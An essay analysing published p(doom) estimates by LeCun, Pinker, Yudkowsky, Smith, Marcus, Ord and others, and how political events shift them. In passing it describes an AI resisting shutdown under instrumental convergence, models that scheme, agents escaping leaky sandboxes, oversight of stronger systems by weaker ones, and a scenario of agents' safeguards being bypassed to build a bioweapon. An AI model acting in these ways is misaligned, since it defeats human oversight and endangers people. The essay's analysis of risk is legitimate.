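Public lists put Yann LeCun's estimate, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy's above 99.9%. None of the nine people in the table seems to have published two comparable estimates at different times. Without such a pair, it is impossible to confirm the common claim that critics like LeCun have stayed near zero throughout the debate, or that people who are almost certain of catastrophe have always been so.

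| Person | Figure | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, formerly at Meta | Below 0.01% | April 2024, in a press report | AI wiping people out |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 0% | March 2024 | None given |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% | December 2023 | None given |
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia | None | | |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist at Harvard | None | | |
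| Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI | 90% or more | November 2024 | None given |
| Max Tegmark, physicist at MIT | Over 90% | April 2025 | Losing control of Earth in a race to AGI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Undated | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Undated | None given |

Andreessen's 0%, taken literally, can never change, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Booch compared his probability to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into one corner and suffocate him. An ordinary bedroom contains roughly 10²⁶ oxygen molecules, and the chance that they all drift into even the same half of the room is a decimal point followed by more than ten trillion trillion zeros. No evidence could raise that to 1%. Both men probably meant that the danger was too small to bother with,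 which could mean one in a billion or one in a thousand.

Huang has complained that Hinton's 10–20% isn't scientific, but he doesn't seem to have offered a number of his own. Pinker objects to the reasoning behind the numbers. In a comment reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he accused people worried about AI of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". That is a reason to expect a low probability, because each dubious assumption makes it less likely that all of them hold. Carlsmith's reviewers had the same doubts but still put a probability on each step. Pinker gave no numbers, so it's unclear whether his estimate would be closer to Thorstad's 0.00002% or Garfinkel's 0.4%.

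### LeCun: from asteroids to nuclear war

| Date | LeCun's words | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | "preposterously ridiculous" | An existential threat from AI |
| June 2023 | "No, this is a projection of human nature on machines" | AI taking over the world |
| April 2024, in a press report | Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out | p(doom) |
| May 2026 | "extremely destructive" | Fears of extinction |
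| September 2026 | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | p(doom) |
| October 2026 | Not worried "at all" | AI wiping out humanity |

LeCun's tone has hardly changed since *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark in the first row. The two comparisons in the table imply very different probabilities, though. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in a million for an asteroid or comet and about one in a thousand for nuclear war. On those estimates, "less likely than an asteroid" means below 0.0001%, while "less likely than a nuclear war" means below 0.1%, a limit a thousand times higher. "A lot less likely" lowers the second limit, but LeCun didn't specify by how much.

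The second limit is even higher if a nuclear holocaust does not have to be an existential catastrophe. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that persuaded Scott Alexander to lower his estimate, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median expert gave 8%. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could therefore sincerely call doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but could not say the same about an asteroid.

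LeCun's newer comparison, that AI is less dangerous than nuclear war, doesn't show that he has become more worried. Anyone who thinks AI is less dangerous than asteroids must also think it is less dangerous than nuclear war, so he could have believed both all along. But the comparison doesn't show that his estimate has stayed the same either, because it is consistent with a thousandfold rise in his odds. He told Axios, which reported the nuclear comparison, that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one.

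The "below 0.01%" figure is not very informative either. The lists attribute it to a news article about another researcher, and it is a hundred times higher than the asteroid comparison implies on Ord's estimate. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* asked whether LeCun had ever claimed that there was "zero threat", or even that the risk was below 0.1%. The commenter understood him to mean that the danger was very low today and that people could reconsider if things began to look bleak. LeCun did call a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump to superintelligence, "utterly impossible", but that is only one route to a catastrophe.

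The headline on LeCun's latest statement, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), applies his phrase "zero concerns" to extinction. In the article, he used that phrase about recent incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue, and said he wasn't worried "at all" about extinction. The difference is small, but neither phrase is a probability, so the headline doesn't justify recording his estimate as 0%.

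### No drive to dominate, and improvement by steps

The main argument for a very low figure is that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. LeCun made this argument to the BBC in 2023, according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. A French summary of his position, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, reports that he regards domination as a trait humans acquired through evolution. Engineers would give AI systems specific objectives and build guardrails into their structure, so the systems would have no reason to want to rule anyone.

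Pinker makes a similar argument in a passage quoted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, where he mocks the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He also objects to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips sacrifices humanity to make more of them. He thinks it too confuses intelligence with a drive for dominance, and that it assumes the system would pursue one goal to insane lengths.

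A commenter under the debate with Aaronson replied that Pinker had missed the other side's argument, known as instrumental convergence. Under this argument, an AI doesn't need testosterone or any enjoyment of power to seek power. Money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well may try to get them and may resist being switched off, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to make paperclips.

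That reply shows that power-seeking could arise without a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show how often it would. A system might have a modest goal that it can reach without much power, or it might have been trained to stop when people tell it to. David Thorstad, who gave the lowest estimate of Carlsmith's reviewers, wanted a stronger argument on this point. LeCun could accept instrumental convergence and still rely on his guardrails. The disagreement would then be about whether human-designed guardrails would hold for a system more capable than humans.

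LeCun also argues that engineers make technology safe by trial and error, as aircraft makers did by learning from crashes. He expects developers to build systems about as clever as a rat, and then a dog, before they reach human-level AI. Each stage would give them a chance to find faults while the consequences were still small.

Learning from early failures works only if the failures are survivable and people respond to them. Aschenbrenner and Soares disagreed about both points in their reviews of Carlsmith's report. If AI moves from harmless to overwhelming in a few months, engineers may not see enough failures to learn from.

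In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), LeCun said that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning" and that present methods wouldn't reach human-level AI "for quite a while". He also warned people not to listen to chief executives, who benefit from exaggerating the power of their products. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because AMI Labs is building a different kind of AI meant to overcome the limits he sees in today's models.

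In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The claim is evidence against his view of machine reasoning. It is weaker evidence against his view of human-level AI, because a system can excel at mathematics and still do badly at physical work or at managing a long project in an unfamiliar place.

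### Scott Alexander's reply to Pinker

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead published an open letter to him in the magazine Quillette. Alexander replied with his own open letter, which quotes Pinker's complaint that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to clever humans and finally to an all-knowing superintelligence. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting.

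Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs no deeper theory than that. He argues that if each generation is better than the last, one will eventually surpass people. He concedes that today's systems are better than people at many tasks and worse at others, but expects them to keep improving until they surpass people even at the tasks the systems now do worst.

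He supports this with evidence that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI systems, he cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in scores on any given test.

He also reviews Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Later models solved such problems easily.

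Pinker admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release products so recklessly, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report on his letter. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. Both admissions ought to raise his estimate of the probability of catastrophe at least a little, but he has never given one, so any change can't be measured.

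Resolving Alexander and Pinker's dispute over intelligence would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. Alexander compares Pinker's position to *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a 2017 spoof paper which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human because "large" can mean so many things. Two of its co-authors, Ben Garfinkel and Max Tegmark, agree that a machine can be more intelligent than a person, but Garfinkel gave a 0.4% probability of catastrophe in his review of Carlsmith's report, while Tegmark gives more than 90%. Alexander's own 20% depends on what the first uncontrollable AIs will want as well as how intelligent they will be. Pinker could accept everything Alexander says about intelligence and still give a very low number on the grounds that AI will not want to dominate.

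### Noah Smith: from about 1% to 10%

The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, raised his estimate from near zero to about 10% in early 2026. In a December 2025 interview, he had put the chance of total extinction at 0.1%. He explained the change in a later interview with Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, titled *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*. He said that his earlier estimate for a collapse of civilization would have been perhaps 1%, and that he now put the chance of extinction or collapse at about 10%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, has also raised a low estimate.

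Going from 1% to 10% multiplies Smith's odds by 11, which roughly matches the title. The earlier 0.1% isn't comparable with the 10%, because it was for extinction and the 10% includes collapses that people survive. Pairing them would show a 111-fold rise in the odds. Shapira suggested that the chance of a collapse from which civilization never recovers might be 5%, but Smith declined to give a number for that.

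He still thinks that a godlike superintelligence would have little reason to kill people, and his estimate of that danger is about the same as before. He was alarmed by the behaviour of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He had expected systems to develop wills of their own, or to go off course, before they became very powerful. Instead they became far more capable while still doing as they were told, like a genie. "A genie is more dangerous than a god", he said, because people can tell a genie to do terrible things.

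In his main scenario, an angry teenager gets around the safeguards on a set of AI agents. The agents set up a shell company, design a hundred versions of a coronavirus with a long incubation period and a very high death rate, and order them from a laboratory. In his next most likely scenario, an agent does something similar because it has misunderstood an instruction.

LeCun and Pinker's argument about the drive to dominate doesn't apply to either scenario. In the first, the AI has no ambition and is dangerous because it obeys. Pinker, who lists bioterrorism among the risks he takes seriously, might therefore assign a higher probability to a catastrophe involving AI than to one that AI starts by itself.

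Smith's reasons for worrying are more convincing than the 10% figure. He discussed the question with several AI models, whose estimates started at about 1.5%, and by his own account "badgered" them until they reached 10%. That shows how far their estimates would move under pressure in one direction. He also looked at a survey of forecasters whose answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second cluster were right. That is a sensible rule for preparing for a danger, but following it doesn't require believing that the danger has a 10% probability.

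### Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy, Leahy and Tegmark

Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist, is less certain of catastrophe than his reputation suggests. Hinton has attributed an estimate of 99.999% to him, but the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, rejects that figure as "an insane degree of confidence". The lists put Yudkowsky's estimate above 95%. Although 95% and 99.999% are only about five percentage points apart, the odds of catastrophe at 99.999% are more than 5,000 times as high.

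Yudkowsky and Soares call it "defeatist" to assign a single p(doom) instead of one for each response society could choose. They complain that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers like baseball cards, and argue that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Their website nevertheless lists other researchers' figures, which they ask readers to treat as reports of an emergency and not as accurate estimates.

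The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional estimate, and an overall estimate can fall a long way while the conditional one stays the same. Suppose someone is 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and 96% sure that somebody will build it, which gives an overall estimate of about 95%. If governments then agreed on a ban that this person thought had an even chance of holding indefinitely, the overall estimate would fall to about 50%, but the person would still be 99% sure that superintelligence would kill everyone.

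Soares's only precisely defined estimate is the 77% in his review of Carlsmith's report. In September 2026 he told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that literally everyone dying was "the most likely outcome". That phrase is consistent with 77%, but also with figures as different as 55% and 99%.

Yampolskiy's range, 99.9% to 99.999999%, is less than 0.1 percentage points wide but spans a 100,000-fold difference in odds, compared with an 81-fold difference for the 10–90% range given by Holden Karnofsky and Jan Leike. Axios lists Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, which is within his range and so isn't evidence that his view changed.

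Yampolskiy thinks that people can't control a superintelligence indefinitely, and has compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. At a constant risk of 10% per decade, the minimum Evan Hubinger gave for the next ten years, the cumulative risk passes 99.9% after about 660 years and 99.999999% after about 1,750. Near-certainty like Yampolskiy's therefore follows if the risk stays at that level forever, but not necessarily if it falls once people have learned to build safe systems. Because his estimate has no deadline, it gives little indication of how dangerous he thinks the next decade is.

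Leahy's figure of 90% or more comes from a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He seems to have given no other figure to compare it with.

Tegmark, who co-founded that institute, gave his own figure of 90% on 30 April 2025, when he and his students published a study of how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. The figure is his estimate of the chance that people lose control of Earth if there is a race to build AGI. In the study, a weaker system tried to keep a stronger one in check in four simulated games. When the stronger system had a 400-point advantage on a rating scale like the one used in chess, supervision succeeded about half the time in the game where it worked best and roughly one time in ten in the others. These results make failure look likely if developers race ahead and rely on this method. But the games are far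 simpler than the real problem, and the 90% is still a personal judgment.

Tegmark and LeCun had already faced each other in 2023 at the Munk Debate in Toronto, on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Bengio argued that it does, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Neither Tegmark nor LeCun has changed sides since. *Munk AI debate*, a blog post by someone who mostly agreed with Tegmark and Bengio, lists five ways in which the two sides talked past each other.

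### Why extreme figures look fixed

Near 0% or 100%, a small change in a stated probability can be a large change in odds. Moving from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, and moving from 99.99% to 99% divides them by about 100, though each is a change of less than one percentage point.

A bound such as "less than 1%" can hide even larger changes. In September 2026 the pseudonymous developer 15, who created the speech-synthesis site 15.ai, put his p(doom) below 1% and said it hadn't changed much. He may well be right, but he could have given the same answer if his estimate had risen from 0.01% to 0.9%, a 90-fold increase in odds.

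One way to apply the same standard to estimates near zero and near certainty is to ask how strong the evidence would have to be to move each person to 10%. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if AI were going to cause a catastrophe than if it were not, or the reverse for someone near certainty.

| Starting point | Odds of catastrophe | Evidence needed to reach 10% |
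|---|---|---|
| LeCun's asteroid comparison, on Ord's estimate (0.0001%) | 1 to 999,999 | About 110,000 times likelier if catastrophe is coming |
| LeCun's listed figure (0.01%) | 1 to 9,999 | About 1,100 times likelier if catastrophe is coming |
| Smith's earlier figure for collapse (1%) | 1 to 99 | 11 times likelier if catastrophe is coming |
| Leahy and Tegmark (90%) | 9 to 1 | 81 times likelier if it is not |
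| Yudkowsky (95%) | 19 to 1 | 171 times likelier if it is not |
| Yampolskiy's lowest figure (99.9%) | 999 to 1 | About 9,000 times likelier if it is not |
| Yampolskiy's highest figure (99.999999%) | 99,999,999 to 1 | About 900 million times likelier if it is not |

These values are minimums for everyone whose figure is a bound. On this measure, LeCun is harder to persuade than Yudkowsky or Tegmark, if he meant the asteroid comparison literally. A probability below one in a million means more than 99.9999% confidence that AI won't destroy humanity, which exceeds the 99.999% that Yudkowsky and Soares's website calls insane.

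Critics can reply that it takes much less evidence to be confident that a detailed prediction of disaster is false than to be confident that it is true, because most such predictions fail, as one of Carlsmith's readers pointed out. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but a weaker reason to go as low as one in a million. People have very little experience of machines more capable than themselves, so they can't have watched many predictions of disaster from such machines fail.

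### What would change their minds

Smith has been the most specific about what would change his estimate. He said he would lower it if he learned that engineering a doomsday virus would always be extremely difficult, or that getting around an AI agent's safeguards was much harder than people claim. He would raise it if someone described a way for AI to kill people that he hadn't considered.

There is already some evidence on the first point. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a designed virus would more likely fail than work, because the sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. But Xing was describing the difficulty today, and Smith's condition was that making a working virus would always be hard.

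Smith also said that seeing AI agents go off track lowers his estimate, because an agent that sometimes disobeys is less useful to someone who wants to destroy the world, and because a small disaster warns society before a large one. As an example, he said American authorities began to watch fertilizer sales closely only after Timothy McVeigh used fertilizer in a bomb. By this reasoning, the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which happened after the interview, should have lowered his estimate slightly.

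LeCun drew no conclusion about p(doom) from the same breach. He told Forlini that the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that OpenAI had put them in leaky, badly designed sandboxes. In his view such incidents are "totally preventable" and so are evidence about OpenAI's engineers rather than about AI. He hasn't said what kind of incident would count against his position. Judging by his forecasts, one would be a language model reaching human-level ability mainly by being made larger. In a March 2025 podcast interview he said there was "absolutely no way in hell" that this would happen.

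Among the researchers near certainty, a lasting international ban would reduce Tegmark's concern about a race. It would also lower Yudkowsky and Soares's overall estimate, judging by the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would lower Yampolskiy's estimate less, because he would need a reason to think that people could control a superintelligence for as long as it exists. A few uneventful years would not reassure any of them much, because they expect the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet.

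Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, as otherwise it resembles a religious argument. A near-certainty with no deadline cannot be falsified, because its holder can always say that the catastrophe is still to come. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline of September 2036, but he said only "more than 10%", so he may well have expected humanity to survive past that date, and its survival would not refute him. A critic's estimate of 0% could be refuted only by the catastrophe itself, which nobody would survive to report.

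## Political and regulatory events given as reasons

A law, a summit or a company's conduct can change a person's p(doom) even if their view of the technology stays the same, because any overall estimate includes a guess about how governments and companies will respond to the danger.

### How expected government action enters an estimate

A researcher's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is usually higher if it assumes no effective government controls than their overall estimate, which allows for the chance that governments will act. The gap depends on how likely the researcher thinks such action is and how much they expect it to help.

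Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, bases his estimate on expected government action more openly than most. His p(doom) is 40%, and the note beside his entry on PauseAI's list reads, "The remaining 60% consists largely of 'we can pause'." On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he called the present path too dangerous to continue and said that a pause would give people time to think.

The note gives no figure for "largely". If a successful pause accounts for 50 points of his 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and good outcomes without a pause account for the other 10, then he puts the chance of catastrophe without a pause at 80% (40 of the remaining 50 points). His overall estimate would also be very sensitive to politics. If he lowered the chance of a pause from 50% to 25%, his overall estimate of catastrophe would rise from 40% to 60% (0.75 × 0.8), with no new evidence about AI.

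Otto Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks. There is no sign that he has revised his stated probability of AI catastrophe because of political events. PauseAI's list had the same note for him in November 2024 and May 2026, but its entries are undated, so he may not have revisited the number. He has followed the politics, though. In a 2023 article, he and Meindertsma pointed out that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had taken up the warning about extinction, and predicted that other leaders would follow.

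In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described five scenarios with different levels of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. Plan E involves almost no effort. He put the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

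Governments are more likely to cooperate in worlds that would have turned out well anyway, as Scott Alexander argued about pauses, so cooperation would not necessarily cut the odds of catastrophe to a fortieth.

Some people's hopes depend less on politics. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky saw a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the groups working on the danger hardly grew in size or influence. Political news, good or bad, should affect someone with this view less than it affects Meindertsma.

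Carlsmith's point about predictable changes of mind applies to politics too, so a law that a forecaster already expected shouldn't change their estimate. Barnett (2023), in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, argued that substantial regulation would probably come by default, and that people worried about AI often assumed humanity would be "asleep at the wheel". If he was right, those people's estimates were too high from the start and should have fallen as governments acted. One commenter, JWS, blamed this assumption on the libertarian leanings of the San Francisco Bay Area circles many of them belonged to. Another reader objected that the government measures of 2023 hadn't come by default, because safety campaigners had put a huge amount of work into them.

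### Gary Marcus: from below 1% to 3%

Marcus raised his estimate in July 2025 because of Elon Musk's conduct and the lack of rules to restrain him. Two months earlier, he had debated Liron Shapira on Doom Debates. The description of the episode, *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira*, presents their disagreement as a p(doom) of about 50% versus one below 1%. Marcus thought catastrophe was likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. He expected most attacks, such as one with a home-made biological weapon, to do a lot of damage before people stopped them.

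In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus lists 11 ingredients that someone might need "to really screw up the planet". They include influence over governments and the world's information, devoted followers, military contracts, a powerful AI under poor control, and a reckless indifference to humanity. He concludes that Musk has them.

Musk's launch of the chatbot Grok 4 on 9 July was the first thing that frightened Marcus. Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, and would at least like to be alive to see it. Marcus contrasted this with Musk's 2014 warning that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots, which could give a badly made AI a physical presence everywhere.

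Marcus's second reason was that he thought xAI was incompetent. For days the company couldn't stop Grok from producing antisemitic remarks, praise for Hitler and sexually violent content. It traced part of the problem to a few small changes, and Marcus inferred from this that it was aligning its models by trial and error. Grok also sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before answering a question.

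Marcus also thought xAI had either skipped the safety checks that other companies do before a release or done them badly. He quoted the MIT professor Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wanted regulation to go beyond voluntary standards, and Marcus himself called for liability, auditing and international treaties. On the day Marcus wrote this, The Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok.

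He put his new p(doom) at "maybe 3%", much higher than a month before. That is roughly a threefold increase if his earlier figure was just under 1%, or about 300-fold if "vanishingly unlikely" meant 0.01%. Both estimates are for nearly the same event. At the end of the post he wrote more loosely of an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", but in May he already thought catastrophes short of extinction were likely, so the 3% can't be his estimate for those.

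Weak regulation probably played a smaller part in the change than its place in the post suggests. The United States already had few rules on AI in May 2025, since President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January. Marcus doesn't mention the revocation. His opinion of Musk and xAI did change between the two statements, and the lack of regulation made that opinion matter more.

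An estimate that depends so much on one person could also fall quickly. Marcus noted that Musk's political influence was shrinking, that Grok was far from human-level AI, and that Musk had almost no chance of getting a billion robots out within the decade. Marcus wrote that Musk might even go back to worrying about the danger.

### Toby Ord: 1 in 10 and no new number

In his talk *The Precipice Revisited* on 4 February 2024, Ord reviewed what had happened since he published his estimate of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI in *The Precipice* in 2020. He judged that competition between companies had increased the danger and that new attention from governments had reduced it.

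Rivalry between OpenAI and Google DeepMind worried people when Ord's book came out, but in 2023 it became a race between some of the largest companies on Earth. Microsoft used its investment in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business, and released a chatbot that threatened some of its users. Google merged its two AI labs and told the combined lab to build ever larger models for its products. Ord feared that companies with less understanding of the danger would push the labs into riskier releases, resist useful regulation, and make it harder for a lab to stop if a system seemed too dangerous.

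The good news came over about 16 months, mostly from governments. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and many other experts signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and The Elders, a group of former world leaders, gave a similar warning. That autumn President Biden signed his executive order on AI, and 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. Ord called these developments "an amazing shift".

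He thought a third change, from game-playing systems to language models, had mixed effects. He also found the overall picture mixed, and gave no new probability for AI. He said he had rounded his original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that "none of them have moved that far".

Ord's unchanged figure is hard to interpret because he rounded it. If he rounded to the nearest factor of ten, 1 in 10 could mean anything from about 3% to about 32%, a 14-fold difference in odds. He may have rounded this figure less coarsely, since he gave pandemics 1 in 30. Either way, his estimate could have doubled or halved without reaching the next round number.

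In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Ord whether his 1 in 10 estimate had drifted up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord replied. He thought humanity had been lucky that language models learn about human values from human writing and aren't agents by default. He thought such accidents had affected safety more than deliberate attempts to steer the technology. He remained very concerned about racing, and saw evidence that companies would cut corners to win. He didn't mention that Biden's executive order, part of the progress he had welcomed in 2024, was no longer in force.

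By November 2025 some of that luck may have been running out. According to a summary of another interview, *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that language models now seek goals and even scheme because of reinforcement learning. He also stressed the need for policy and for openness from the leading companies. He doesn't seem to have replaced his 1 in 10 estimate.

In his 2024 talk, Ord also said that the risk from climate change had fallen for two reasons. Countries had cut their emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the risk itself, and scientists had found that extreme warming was less likely than they had feared, which showed that the risk had always been lower. Government action on AI can likewise change the risk and provide evidence about its size. These effects can point in opposite directions, which can make political news hard to interpret. An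 effective treaty would make a catastrophe less likely, but a government's alarm may reflect information that others lack, so it can also be evidence that the danger is greater than people thought.

### Good political news in 2023

At least one person lowered their estimate in response to the same events that left Ord undecided. In the forum discussion *How did you update on AI safety in 2023*, a contributor who was about to join the British government's AI Safety Institute reported going from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously in a way the contributor hadn't predicted. GPT-4's abilities had mostly not surprised the contributor, so nearly all the new information was political.

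The fall is small. It cuts the odds by about a fifth, which is less than Paul Christiano said his own answers varied from one day to the next. The contributor also gave a technical reason to be less worried about the next few years, which is that language models don't act much like agents by default. Someone who has just taken a job in a government institute is likely to think well of government action, but they may equally have taken the job because they already did.

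Another participant's p(doom) had also gone down, because the ideas about AI that people considered respectable had shifted dramatically. This person gave no number, and called the drop moderate because powerful AI now seemed likely to arrive sooner.

Daniel Kokotajlo gave several political reasons for hope that year. Hinton and Bengio had spoken out, the public and officials had responded to the warnings better than he expected, and OpenAI kept repeating that superintelligence might kill everyone and needed regulation. He thought this had nearly ruled out one bad future, in which companies insist that AI is safe and governments believe them until it is too late. He thought the most likely bad future was still possible, in which governments pass rules but companies water them down or fear of China undoes them. He had already expected the large companies to start racing, so the race didn't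 make him more pessimistic.

A commenter who replied to him drew the opposite conclusion from much the same news. The commenter thought things were going better than their middle expectation, but their p(doom) had risen because the news had ruled out the best futures, such as one in which humanity handles the danger especially well.

Both reactions can be reasonable, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone thinks the world might respond well, muddle through or ignore the danger.

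| Response | Chance of catastrophe | Probability before the news | Probability after the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds well | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Muddles through | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| Ignores the danger | 90% | 20% | 5% |
| Overall estimate | | 42% | 48% |

The worst response has become much less likely, but so has the best one, and the overall estimate has risen by six points as a result. Kokotajlo told the commenter that he had considered the best futures very unlikely since 2021. The same news could therefore only improve his outlook.

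### Liam Robins: official attention as comfort and as warning

Liam Robins, a blogger in Washington, published a p(doom) of 3.38% in June 2025 and 17.42% in the summer of 2026. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives his reasons in unusual detail, including political reasons for both a higher and a lower estimate.

He multiplies the chances that each of a series of reassuring claims about AI is false. One is that people would identify a misaligned human-level AI and stop it from taking over. He gave this claim a 30% chance, and had become more optimistic about it because several alarming but limited AI incidents had attracted the attention of companies and officials. Noah Smith also thought such incidents lower the risk, for the same reason.

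In 2025 Robins had also lowered his estimate because government officials and AI developers, who should know most about the danger, seemed unworried. He later called this reasoning politically naive, since officials might have missed the risk or been afraid to mention it. Both groups had also begun to voice concern. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help slow AI progress. The Trump administration had temporarily restricted access to two Anthropic models in June. Robins thought the restriction was sloppy but welcomed the concern behind it. Official attention made him more hopeful that a dangerous AI could be stopped, but it also removed one of his earlier reasons for doubting the danger.

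Neither effect explains most of the rise. His calculation from the claims alone went from 37.5% to 42.2%. He then gave a 60% weight to superforecasters, whose median chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%, and the rest to his own view:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Applying the new method to his old 37.5% would have given about 15.5%, so only two of the 14 points come from his new answers to the claims. The other 12 come from the change of method, which includes dropping the allowance for silent officials. The result is also less exact than its decimals suggest. He called the 60% weight largely arbitrary, and last year's weight of 80% would have given about 9%.

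His starting point may have been higher as well. He had discussed the 3.38% estimate on Doom Debates, in an episode Shapira titled *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. If the estimate doubled to about 7% during the episode, his odds rose about threefold over the following year rather than sixfold.

### Whether politics mostly pushes estimates up

The record is thin, but it doesn't show politics pushing estimates mainly upward.

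| Person | Stated figures | Political reason | Direction in which it pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Below 1% to 3%, 2025 | Musk's conduct and weak regulation | Up |
| Ord | 1 in 10 in 2020, not replaced | Racing between companies | Up |
| Ord | The same | New attention from governments | Down |
| Contributor to the 2023 forum discussion | About 30% to 25% | Governments took GPT-4 seriously | Down |
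| Robins | 3.38% to 17.42%, 2025 to 2026 | Companies and officials reacted to AI incidents | Down |
| Robins | The same | Insiders were no longer silent | Up |

Marcus made the largest change, measured in odds, of those attributed mainly to people's conduct and weak rules, though he moved only two or three percentage points. At least one person lowered their stated probability by five points because of good political news, and Alexander thought the possibility of a pause lowered his by a few points.

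Good political news has had little effect on researchers' estimates, partly because governments tend to act when AI itself becomes more alarming. GPT-4 led governments to send ministers to a summit, but it also convinced many people that powerful AI would arrive sooner. Someone who takes both into account may end up with a probability close to their original one, as Ord did.

Political attention to AI can also fall well short of control over it. Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that requirements for independent audits of AI were slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress. METR still depended on the companies for access, although Anthropic had promised six METR employees access to its premises and researchers similar to that of its own staff. A forecaster could see this as a first step towards effective oversight or as evidence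 that outsiders had little power.

Anyone who lowers their p(doom) after a summit is assuming that political attention will last, and it may not. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he expected humanity to unite against a clear danger, but within months he saw countries and parties divide over Covid-19. He concluded that people have only a short time after a shock to agree on anything, and he was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic.

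## Whether the estimates have gathered between 10% and 25%

People often claim that p(doom) estimates have gathered between 10% and 25%, and the figures reporters repeat most often fit that range. Hinton usually gives 10–20%, Bengio has given 20%, Musk 10–20%, and Amodei first 10–25% and then 25%.

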